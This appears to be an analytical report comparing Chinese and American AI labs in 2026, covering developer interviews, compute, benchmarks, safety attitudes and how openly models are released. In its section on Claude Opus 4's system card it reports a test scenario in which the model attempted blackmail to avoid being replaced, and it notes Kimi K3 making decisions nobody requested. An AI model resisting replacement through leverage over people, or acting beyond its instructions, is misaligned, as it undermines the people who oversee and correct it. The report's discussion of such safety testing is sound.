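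Investors now value Chinese AI start-ups more highly than the Sceptic expected. In early 2025 the Sceptic could say that none of the major ones was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. By mid-July 2026 Z.ai's market value had at times exceeded $127 billion, although its revenue the year before was $106 million. Its shares then fell 40 percent in two days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so investors may not be a dependable source of money.

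China's aims may still matter despite the 2026 models. Most measurements still put those models some months behind the American frontier, and a company can follow at that distance by improving on methods that others have already shown to work. Taking the lead might require far more computing power than Chinese investors will pay for, and the state's willingness to concentrate resources would then matter much more. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it would change its assessment if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources and speaking differently about AGI. There has since been some movement in that direction. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that its valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will guarantee its long-term success.

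## What do interviews with Chinese developers show?

People who work in Chinese laboratories can explain things that official plans rarely do, such as how a laboratory divides its chips or why a good researcher leaves. Several senior ones discussed such things in public on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a meeting in Beijing that Tsinghua University held jointly with Z.ai. The panel included Z.ai's founder Tang Jie, the computer scientist Yang Qiang, Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Tencent. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a talk. DeepSeek sent nobody, apparently because it was busy with a new model, according to a note in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged translation of the proceedings.

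### Lin Junyang's 20 percent

The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question, since speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said 20 percent and added that this was already very optimistic.

A second translation, in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), has the same number. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* and OODA Loop both gave a slightly lower figure, "less than 20" percent. Some reports also changed the event being forecast. Business Today (2026), relaying Bloomberg, gave the odds of a Chinese company leapfrogging the American leaders "through fundamental breakthroughs". That is narrower than what Li asked about, because a company could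 also take the lead by applying known methods better. The question asked on stage is therefore the better one for scoring Lin's forecast between 2029 and 2031, although it leaves "leading" undefined.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much. He was at least as concerned about how laboratories use it. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers took up most of what his own team had. This can make the gap in computing power for research much larger than the gap in total computing power. Suppose an American laboratory has 20 units of computing power and uses half for research, while a Chinese one has 1 unit and uses a tenth. The American laboratory then has 20 times as much computing power overall but 100 times as much for research. These shares are invented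 for illustration, and benchmark scores don't show what the real ones are.

Tang warned in his talk that Chinese open-weight releases might give the impression that China had overtaken the United States. He thought the gap might still be widening, because most American models are closed. Geopolitechs' introduction quotes him more mildly, as saying that the gap "may not have narrowed". Outsiders can test closed models through their developers' services, so closure alone does not hide the gap. But Tang was right that doing well among open-weight models does not mean leading overall.

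Yao was more hopeful and thought it quite likely that a Chinese company would lead in AI. He said Chinese companies had repeatedly copied foreign products and then improved on them, as they did with electric cars. To take the lead in AI, they would need better chipmaking machines, business customers willing to pay and, above all, more people willing to take risks. Pretraining is very hard, but many Chinese researchers work on it because others have shown that it succeeds. Far fewer will work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after training, because nobody knows whether it can be done. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead the next major change in methods, Yao named OpenAI.

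News coverage made the meeting sound gloomier than it was. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported the speakers' warning that the gap with the best American models remained wide and could grow. But two of the four panellists, Yao and Yang Qiang, were fairly optimistic. Yang expected Chinese companies to do well, especially in consumer products. The Decoder reported Yao's optimism but credited him with a forecast that China would catch up in three to five years. In both translations, that period comes from Li's question, and Yao gave neither a date nor a percentage.

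### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* counts two media interviews, both with the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024. In the first, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said that his hedge fund's language models had no direct connection with finance and that he had set up a separate company to build them. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, so he had less reason than most founders to promise quick profits.

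A much longer record of Liang's views comes from a private meeting with investors. Beliūnas (2026) dates the meeting to 20 May 2026 and says the recording lasts 3 hours and 44 minutes. Minutes and a supposed transcript spread online in July, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed them by then. Before the leak, a source had told the South China Morning Post about an online meeting at which Liang repeatedly stressed his commitment to AGI. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online accounts of his remarks. These reports make it likely that the documents reflect a real meeting, but they do not verify any particular figure in them.

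According to the minutes, DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies while using about a twentieth of their computing power. It wanted to narrow the gap to three to six months. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang, 2026) summarised these figures for the Chinese news service Yicai. That spring, DeepSeek's own published benchmarks had suggested a gap of two months, and CAISI had measured a gap of eight.

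Liang may have been comparing DeepSeek with models that the public could not use. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted it to seek outside money. Liang was also pitching to investors, and a large gap that computing power could close is a good argument for investing in a company that plans to buy more of it.

His explanations for the gap also varied. In the minutes, he attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing resources. In the questions and answers that Momentum Works (2026) translated, he put much more emphasis on data. He said that DeepSeek could not afford expert labelling on the American scale and that half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves. But when an investor asked whether the new funds would go into this work, he replied that the bottleneck was time and that more money would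 not speed it up. He expected Chinese laboratories to have the problem fairly well under control within a year.

These answers lead to different forecasts. If computing power explains everything, DeepSeek's progress depends on chips and export controls. If expert data matters more, the company could improve noticeably by mid-2027 even without many new chips.

### How laboratories spend their chips and time

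Zhang Chi worked on mathematics at ByteDance's AI division, Seed, for about a year before moving to Peking University. In April 2026 he described the job to podcast host Chang Che in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. He said the fastest chips went to the pretraining and post-training teams, while his team used Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Seed also had Chinese chips, but he did not think any team in a hurry trained models on them.

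Zhang's team was originally set up to do research. It built a system that performed at silver-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result he thought his managers wanted mainly for publicity. The company then expected the team to help improve its main models. Zhang found this work dull, which was one reason he left. Lin had also complained that customers' needs left little room for research at Alibaba.

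He also repeated a rumour that Google could train a model from start to finish in three months, while ByteDance needed six. If that is right, Google can learn from eight training rounds in two years and ByteDance from four. The rumour may be wrong, but training speed is worth asking about because it affects future models more than it affects current scores.

Each manager at ByteDance was responsible for particular benchmarks, and poor results could hurt an employee's evaluation. Zhang said friends at other Chinese companies described similar habits. He thought every large Chinese company had a model that looked competitive on paper, but he preferred American coding agents for his own work. He recalled that ByteDance's Seed team had decided by December 2024 that it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o by its own standard. The team soon saw DeepSeek's reasoning model and concluded that its own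 was not good enough.

Tang said that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 did well on coding benchmarks in July 2025, but users found that it couldn't build a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single request. The company then collected many realistic programming environments and used them for reinforcement learning. At the same meeting, Yao criticized Chinese laboratories for paying too much attention to rankings and praised DeepSeek for caring less about them.

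Zhang described distillation as another shortcut. Paying an expert to write a detailed solution is slow and expensive, while an American model can produce one almost immediately. He would not be explicit about who did this, but he thought Chinese laboratories had spent too much time on distillation and too little on producing their own data. This fits Liang's remark that Chinese laboratories had been working seriously on expert data for only about half a year. If Zhang is right, a laboratory that copies answers for years will struggle to replace them when it loses access to American models.

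Morale was better than Chinese technology companies' reputation might suggest. Zhang's team arrived at about half past ten, took a two-hour midday break when many napped, and left at around nine in the evening. They had one group meeting a week. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, reports that DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and spend no more than half their time on required tasks. They can spend the rest on their own ideas if computing power is available.

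Liang and Lin seem to disagree about what limits new ideas. Liang told investors that exploratory research needs many people thinking about a problem but very few chips, while Lin emphasised the computing power that American laboratories devote to such work. They may have different stages of research in mind. A small experiment can suggest a new method, but a laboratory has to train a large model to learn whether it still works at that size. If Yao is right that caution is the main obstacle, more chips would help Chinese laboratories follow American methods faster without making them much more original.

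### Attitudes to risk and safety

In July 2026 Graylin spoke with people from Chinese laboratories at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues report that these people generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome, rather than as a research goal. Contacts close to the regulators mostly used "safety" to mean security and control over information. The laboratories' priorities largely left out the possibility that people might lose control of an advanced AI system.

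Liang's investor meeting gives a similar impression. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in about four hours. This is weak evidence about DeepSeek's research, since fundraising meetings have other purposes. At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin argued that fear should not stop progress towards AGI. But Lin told the panel that he worried less about what models might say than about what they might do when acting without instructions. He compared building such agents to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities.

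Triolo attended the same Shanghai conference as Graylin and came away thinking that China's safety work had advanced a great deal in a year. He paid most attention to research institutes, especially the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, presented a plan for testing models and agents throughout their development. Graylin's judgement mainly concerned companies, so both observers could be right. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory had legal authority to examine other developers' models before release. The institutes' progress is therefore weak evidence of how carefully Moonshot or DeepSeek test their own models.

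Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions made Chinese AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power would test their models less thoroughly. This is plausible, but anyone who wants more chips has a reason to say it. A laboratory that got more chips might use them to train a larger model rather than to do more testing. Figures for the share of computing power that companies used for testing before and after a large delivery of chips would be better evidence, but none of the interviewees gave any.

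### Who benefits from pessimism?

The speakers had reasons both to overstate and to understate the gap. The table also includes Zhang Yaqin, the Tsinghua researcher who said in October that the gap was two to three months.

| Speaker, 2026 | View of the gap | Reason to sound pessimistic | Reason to sound optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Z.ai, January | May be widening | He wanted the government to help researchers | His company had listed its shares two days earlier |
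| Lin Junyang, Alibaba, January | 20 percent chance of a Chinese leader | His team was short of computing power | The occasion called for encouragement |
| Zhang Chi, formerly ByteDance, April | Widening | He had left for research that companies were not funding | None obvious |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek, May | 12 to 18 months | He was raising money to expand | The same investors were valuing his company at over $50 billion |
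| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University, October | 2 to 3 months | None obvious | He was speaking to a state newspaper |

A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. Tang's warning partly meets this standard. Z.ai and MiniMax had just raised more than $1 billion between them on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and a founder would normally want to tell new investors that his company was catching up. Zhang Chi predicted in April that the leaders of newly listed companies, including Z.ai, would say this, but Tang had already said the opposite. However, people at AGI-Next were also seeking resources, which gave them little reason to say the race was won. Tang suggested there that the state could help give talented researchers more time for original work, and the moderator closed the panel with an appeal for more money and computing power.

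Modesty could also push estimates down. A speaker who predicts victory in front of his rivals looks boastful, and a cautious forecast does less damage to his reputation if it proves wrong. Lin's remark about cold water suggests that he also felt some pressure to be optimistic at AGI-Next. Without knowing which pressure was stronger, a forecaster can't tell whether to adjust Lin's 20 percent up or down.

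Political caution probably affects which subjects people discuss more than it affects the numbers they give. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to close their models, although newspapers reported that month that officials were considering export limits. People say more in private. According to ChinaTalk, Liang said in the leaked minutes that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which an executive would be unlikely to say in public. Since the leak appears to have disrupted a funding round, other founders will probably be more careful even in closed meetings.

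The interviews also suffer from selection bias. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* observes that Chinese AI founders tend to avoid the media. The speakers at AGI-Next were senior people representing their companies. Zhang Chi could speak more freely because he had left ByteDance about a month earlier, but people who leave a company are often less satisfied than those who stay. He had also worked on one mathematics team and knew other laboratories only through friends. In Shanghai, the American visitors heard from people who were willing to meet them, several of whom wanted Washington to lift restrictions.

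Kai-Fu Lee's six-month estimate needs the same scrutiny. Lee heads the AI company 01.AI and chairs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, according to Fudan University, so he gains when investors think well of Chinese AI. Comparing his estimate with Liang's 12 to 18 months also requires knowing when Lee made it and which models he was comparing. A gap of the same length could be closing or widening, depending on the date.

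### The January forecasts after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 just over six months after AGI-Next, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 a month earlier. Neither model refutes Lin's forecast, which was about which company would lead between 2029 and 2031, and neither company had taken the overall lead by late 2026. Even if a Chinese company does lead in 2030, that would not show that his 20 percent estimate was unreasonable, because events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. Kimi K3 is still a reason to consider a somewhat higher figure, since it shows that a Chinese start-up could stay within a few months of the frontier despite the chip shortage Lin described.

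Tang's warning has held up less well. If the gap had widened, Chinese models should have fallen further behind during 2026. Most measurements from the second half of 2026 put them three to seven months behind, compared with Epoch AI's average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The methods differ, so this does not prove that the gap shrank, but it gives little support to the idea that the delay grew. Tang could still be right about the gap in ability or about unreleased models.

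Zhang Chi was harshest about coding agents, saying in April that he didn't find the Chinese ones useful at all. Three months later, Kimi K3 proved strongest at coding and agentic work. Zhang distrusts benchmarks, but the model also did well on a private test of office tasks. His description of ByteDance may still be accurate, because another company made Kimi K3.

Later statements sound more confident, but they come from different people. Zhang Yaqin's estimate of two to three months does not show that Tang or Lin changed his mind after Kimi K3. An interviewer would have to ask the same panel the January question again to measure a change of opinion.

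Yao's view has held up best. He expected Chinese teams to catch up quickly once someone else had shown that a method worked, and Kimi K3 followed comparable American models by a few months. His claim that Chinese teams avoid unproven research is harder to judge. At AGI-Next, Yang Zhilin presented Kimi Linear, a new way for a model to handle long texts that he said ran six to ten times faster. Moonshot later credited Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture. This was original engineering, but it improved a kind of model that others had already shown to work. Continual learning would be a better test. Yao said Chinese researchers avoid this problem, and Liang has since told investors that DeepSeek means to solve it before anything else, though he admitted that nobody has found a working method yet.

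## How open are Chinese and American releases?

Moonshot and Anthropic disclose different things about their models, which the labels "open" and "closed" don't show. Moonshot credited Kimi K3's gains to its new architecture, and other engineers can examine that claim because the company published the design, the weights and some of the code. Anthropic keeps the design and weights of its Claude models private but publishes long accounts of how they behave in safety tests.

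*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of Chinese open-weight developers, describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone can download. Many people reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers also share training data and code, which few developers do. Even a gradient is a simplification, because a developer can release a model's weights while disclosing little about its training data.

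### The parts of openness

| Part | What the developer provides | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Access through a service | An app, or an API that lets other programs send requests | Answers, speed and price, with the developer's filters in place |
| Weights | The file of trained parameters | Size, memory needs, test scores, and how further training changes the model |
| Licence | Terms of use for the weights or code | Who may host, change or sell the model |
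| Technical report | An account of the design and training | Whether the methods work when others try them |
| Training code | The programs that trained the model | Whether the training ran as the report describes |
| Training data | The texts and examples, or a detailed list of them | Leaked test questions, other models' outputs, copyrighted works |
| Safety evaluations | Results of tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Which risks the developer looked for and what it found |
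| Compute | Chip-hours or the number of operations | The cost of the final training run and how many chips it needed |

Kimi K3 illustrates what releasing a model's weights adds to offering it as a service. Moonshot opened the service on 16 July 2026 and promised in its launch post to release the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that Moonshot had not disclosed the number of active parameters, the training data and methods, or the licence.

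Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for each token, called active parameters, largely determine how much computing the model needs. One outside estimate before the release was 50 billion active parameters. The model card, a description that Moonshot published with the weights, gives 104 billion, so a forecast of running costs based on the estimate would have been about half the correct figure.

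Outsiders can also check the model card against the downloaded file. The card lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a four-bit format for the weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), reports a download of 1.56 terabytes. The extra 0.16 terabytes could be scaling factors and some parameters stored in a more precise format, which such files usually include.

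The file size determines the minimum number of chips needed to hold the model. Six of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes, so eleven would be needed. A service would also need memory for its users' conversations, which these counts exclude.

Estimating training compute requires one more number. A common rule is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Moonshot's report on its earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

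6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot made by training K2 further, took 4.2 × 10^24 operations, so the rule gives a sensible result. With the same number of tokens, Kimi K3 would have needed about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, and twice as many tokens would have doubled that. Researchers can get the parameter count from the weights, but they need the developer to disclose the token count.

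### Licences

DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 carry the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and resell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is also permissive and protects users from patent claims by the company. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese licences had become looser by 2025. A year earlier, Alibaba had limited some versions of Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek had restricted large-scale commercial use of V3. Tencent was an exception, and Interconnects (2025) described its licences as very strict in a ranking of 19 Chinese laboratories.

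Moonshot has since become more restrictive. Its licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT text, requiring commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Moonshot kept this condition in the Kimi K3 License and added another for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially.

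That revenue doesn't have to come from Kimi K3, so a small hosting business that belongs to a large group needs an agreement, but a car maker with billions in sales can run the model for its own staff without one. Neither condition applies to a laboratory that only wants to test the model. Willison points out that Moonshot consistently calls Kimi K3 "open weight" rather than "open source", which is accurate.

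Moonshot released much of its engineering work under looser terms than its model weights. *Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, a set of notes by an outside developer, counts six code repositories under the MIT or Apache licence. They include software for coordinating a model's experts across many chips and for running isolated practice environments, so a rival can reuse these tools without accepting the terms on the weights.

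### What the main developers publish

The table compares well-documented releases, several of which are older than the companies' current flagships. Newer models may come with more or fewer documents. Three of the Chinese rows draw on Meinhardt and colleagues' survey. The closed American models are ones scored in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a regular assessment of what AI companies disclose.

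| Developer and release | Weights and licence | Design | Training data | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes, own licence | Size, architecture, methods, some training code | Collection method only | No system card at launch, no safety section on the model card |
| DeepSeek, R1, January 2025 | Yes, MIT | Size, architecture, methods | No | 12 pages, added later |
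| Alibaba, Qwen3, April 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Size, architecture, methods | No | None in the survey's entry |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5, July 2025 | Yes, MIT | Size, architecture, methods | No | None in the survey's entry |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No | No size or architecture | Kinds of sources only | Long system card |
| OpenAI, o3, April 2025 | No | No size or architecture | Kinds of sources only | System card |
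| Google, Gemini 2.5, 2025 | No | No size | Kinds of sources only | Model card and technical report |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Size, architecture, chip-hours | General description | Model card, with tests after hostile retraining |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3, November 2025 | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Size, architecture, training code | Yes | Benchmark scores |

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, comes closest to full openness. It publishes the training data and code for Olmo, along with copies of the model from different points in training, so that researchers can trace how an ability developed. Nvidia also releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models. Chinese developers have released data too, but mostly for smaller models. Interconnects mentions a 7-billion-parameter model that the research community Multimodal Art Projection released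 with its data.

Leading American AI companies seldom publish the weights of their best models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open-weight model on Arena's leaderboard in early December 2025, but Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 Chinese releases above it. The top Chinese release, GLM-4.6, led it by 74 points, so voters would have preferred GLM-4.6's answers about 60% of the time. Meta's Muse Glimmer and the models of Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, have since given outsiders more American weights to study.

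Forecasters have therefore been able to learn more from released weights about the Chinese frontier than about the American one. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 has the best model Moonshot offered that July, but they can learn little from gpt-oss-120b about the size or design of GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same week. Alibaba's Qwen 4 is an exception. It is available only as a service, so outsiders know only what Alibaba discloses about how it works.

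### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4 side by side

Claude Opus 4 is 14 months older than Kimi K3, but it is a useful comparison because Stanford's index has scored the Claude 4 models. Anthropic described Opus 4 in a system card, the name American companies often use for a document about a model's tests and risks.

Moonshot discloses much more about Kimi K3's architecture than Anthropic does about Claude Opus 4's. Kimi K3's model card lists 93 layers and 896 experts, 16 of which handle each token. In 24 layers, the model uses conventional attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. The other 69 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot kept some conventional layers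 because the running summary captures less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 does not give the model's size, number of layers or architecture.

Moonshot's 47-page technical report also describes the training. According to GenAI Assembling, the company trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into a single model. It created 51.2 million isolated computer environments for training and testing. But Moonshot didn't release the training datasets. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that the company described only how it collected them, so nobody could rebuild the model from scratch.

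That omission matters for the dispute over distillation, because outsiders can't check either side's claim without the data. The report says that Moonshot built its nine teachers itself, while the US agencies allege that it also trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Both could be true. Anthropic discloses little more about Claude Opus 4. It lists public web pages, data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to their use, and text that Anthropic generated, but it gives no amounts.

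Moonshot's model card describes the conditions of its ability tests in unusual detail. On SWE-Marathon, a test made up of long programming jobs, Kimi K3 scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 35. According to a footnote, Anthropic's service did not let Fable 5 itself complete 35 percent of its tasks, and these fallbacks may have lowered its score. Readers therefore have good reason to discount Kimi K3's lead. The card also shows that Moonshot's own agent software barely helped on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark where Kimi K3 scored 67.5 with it and 67.3 with another developer's. Moonshot acknowledges in the report's abstract that Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

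Moonshot said far less about dangers. At launch it named three limitations, which the Italian company noze summarised on its blog. Output could become unstable if other software failed to pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, the model sometimes made decisions nobody had asked for, and it felt less polished to use than its American rivals. Unrequested decisions are a safety problem in a model that can run programs, but Moonshot presented them as a product limitation. Handy AI's *Model Drop* found no system card at launch, and the later model card has no section on safety.

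Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 runs to more than 100 pages, most of them about safety. Anthropic tested whether the model would help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and whether it would act against its developers' wishes. In one invented scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and that the engineer was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs. The card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing an early version. Anthropic released the finished Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons.

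Publishing such a card can make a company look careful, but this one is more than advertising because it reported an embarrassing blackmail result that made headlines. Its main weakness is that outsiders need Anthropic's permission to examine the early version that worried Apollo Research or to run the final version without safeguards.

### Do American laboratories disclose more about safety?

The two releases fit a common view that Chinese laboratories disclose more about the model and American ones more about safety testing. The view is largely right about model design, at least when open-weight Chinese models are compared with the leading closed American ones. Laboratories published the weights, architecture, code and a technical report for all four Chinese model families in Meinhardt and colleagues' survey, although the report usually came one to three weeks after the model. Stanford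 CRFM gave OpenAI, Google and xAI no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Safety disclosure is more mixed. Two of the four Chinese families in the survey had published safety evaluations. DeepSeek included a 12-page safety report in a peer-reviewed paper on R1, which appeared in Nature about eight months after the model. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 has a section describing its researchers' attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. This tests whether the model refuses, which is easier to measure than how much it could actually help someone build a weapon. Kimi K3 launched with less safety documentation, which suggests that Moonshot had not made such disclosure a habit.

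American companies also differ in how promptly they publish safety information. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only in August, after researchers at other companies had criticised the omission. Anthropic and OpenAI usually publish a system card on the day of release. An average for American laboratories would hide this difference, so it is better to ask about particular companies.

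OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows that a release can be both open and tested for misuse. The company published the weights, the architecture and the computing time used for training, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It also retrained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk.

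Such a test would be especially useful for Kimi K3. The British and American government institutes that tested it in July found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But users can often train away an open-weight model's safeguards, so it matters more how dangerous the model can become after someone has tried to make it dangerous.

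A laboratory may have tested a model even if it hasn't published a safety report. Chinese rules require companies to assess a chatbot before they offer it to the public, and companies generally keep the results private. Those assessments concentrate on forbidden content, which fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai about safety as compliance. Forecasters can't tell from the absence of a published report whether Chinese laboratories test for loss of control.

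### Why the rankings differ

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in December 2025. The indicators cover how a company obtains data and computing power, what it says about the model, and what happens after release, including how people use the model and whom they can hold to account. The table gives eight of the scores from the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

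| Company and model | Score | Weights available | Who compiled the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | Yes | IBM |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | No | Index team |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | No | Google |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | No | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | Yes | Index team |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | Yes | Meta |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 26 | Yes | Index team |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | No | Index team |

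DeepSeek scored below Anthropic even though anyone can download R1's weights. A company that releases weights answers only a few of the 100 questions by doing so. Readers can't learn from the weights where the data came from, how many people use the model or what the company does when something goes wrong. Stanford CRFM found that American companies scored higher on average than the others because they disclosed more about what happens after release, such as usage and accountability.

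Those averages depend heavily on IBM. The nine American companies averaged 43 and the four others 35.5, but without IBM the American average drops to 36.5. IBM also raises the average for open-weight developers. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30, against about 35 for the closed developers. The index therefore gives little support to the claim that either country, or either release strategy, is generally more transparent.

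Companies could also raise their scores by submitting their own reports, in which they could disclose facts they had not published before. The seven that did so averaged 54. The index team gathered the evidence for the other six, including both Chinese companies, and they averaged 25. Companies with more to show were probably more willing to submit a report, so submitting one is unlikely to explain the whole difference. DeepSeek and Alibaba may still have scored lower because they did not submit reports.

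The average for all 13 companies fell by 17 points from the previous year, to 41. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, because Stanford CRFM had made several indicators stricter and added new ones. Companies may also have disclosed less, since OpenAI's 14-point drop and Meta's 29-point drop both followed releases with less detailed documentation. The scores alone don't show how much each cause contributed.

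Interconnects' 2025 ranking gives almost the opposite impression of DeepSeek, which it placed first among Chinese laboratories. It ranked them by the quality and quantity of their contributions to open AI, so strong models with free licences counted heavily and missing information about data counted very little. Interconnects put ByteDance in a low tier, "on the rise", despite its well-regarded research and large teams. The ranking does not measure how good ByteDance's unpublished models were, and Interconnects warned readers not to take it as a list of raw ability.

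Artificial Analysis launched an Openness Index in late 2025 that falls between these approaches. It gives up to 18 points for access to the weights, the licence, and disclosure of data and methods. The Allen Institute's Olmo led at launch with 16 points. A typical Chinese open-weight model scores well on weights and licence but loses points on data. Such models fare better on this index than on Stanford's because it excludes user complaints and company policies.

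Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, published a narrower study in 2026. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it reviewed what 13 developers disclose about usage, effects on society and incidents after release. A forecaster could largely ignore these subjects when estimating capability, but a regulator needs to know about them. A regulator might therefore reasonably prefer Anthropic's disclosures to DeepSeek's, while an engineer prefers DeepSeek's, because each values the information relevant to their work.

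### What forecasters can learn from an open release

Independent testing is the greatest benefit of releasing weights. The government institutes published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, and TechInformed reports that they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. The security company Irregular later tested a copy on computers it controlled. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it found the model particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Irregular could be sure which model it was testing and can repeat the tests even if Moonshot withdraws its service.

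Researchers can also use published weights to correct old estimates. Agent software improves, and a better set-up can bring out abilities that the first testers missed. Researchers can retest Kimi K3 in 2028 to measure what it could really do in 2026, which would improve any estimate of the 2026 gap. They can retest a closed American model only while its developer keeps it running.

A model's size and architecture are less informative about its cost than they seem. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and Kimi K3 has about twice as many, so Kimi K3 should need roughly twice as much computing per token. Yet in Artificial Analysis' tests, an average task cost more than 20 times as much with Kimi K3. The rest of the difference comes from how many tokens each model uses and what its provider charges.

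Development costs are even harder to estimate, because an account of the final training run, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, leaves out the cost of earlier research and failed experiments.

Uneven disclosure also weakens comparisons between countries. In Epoch AI's comparison of training compute for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the Kimi estimate rests on published parameter and token counts, while the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. If GPT-5 used half the estimated compute, it would have used eight times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking, not sixteen. Most of the uncertainty comes from OpenAI's lack of disclosure, so more disclosure by Moonshot would barely reduce it.

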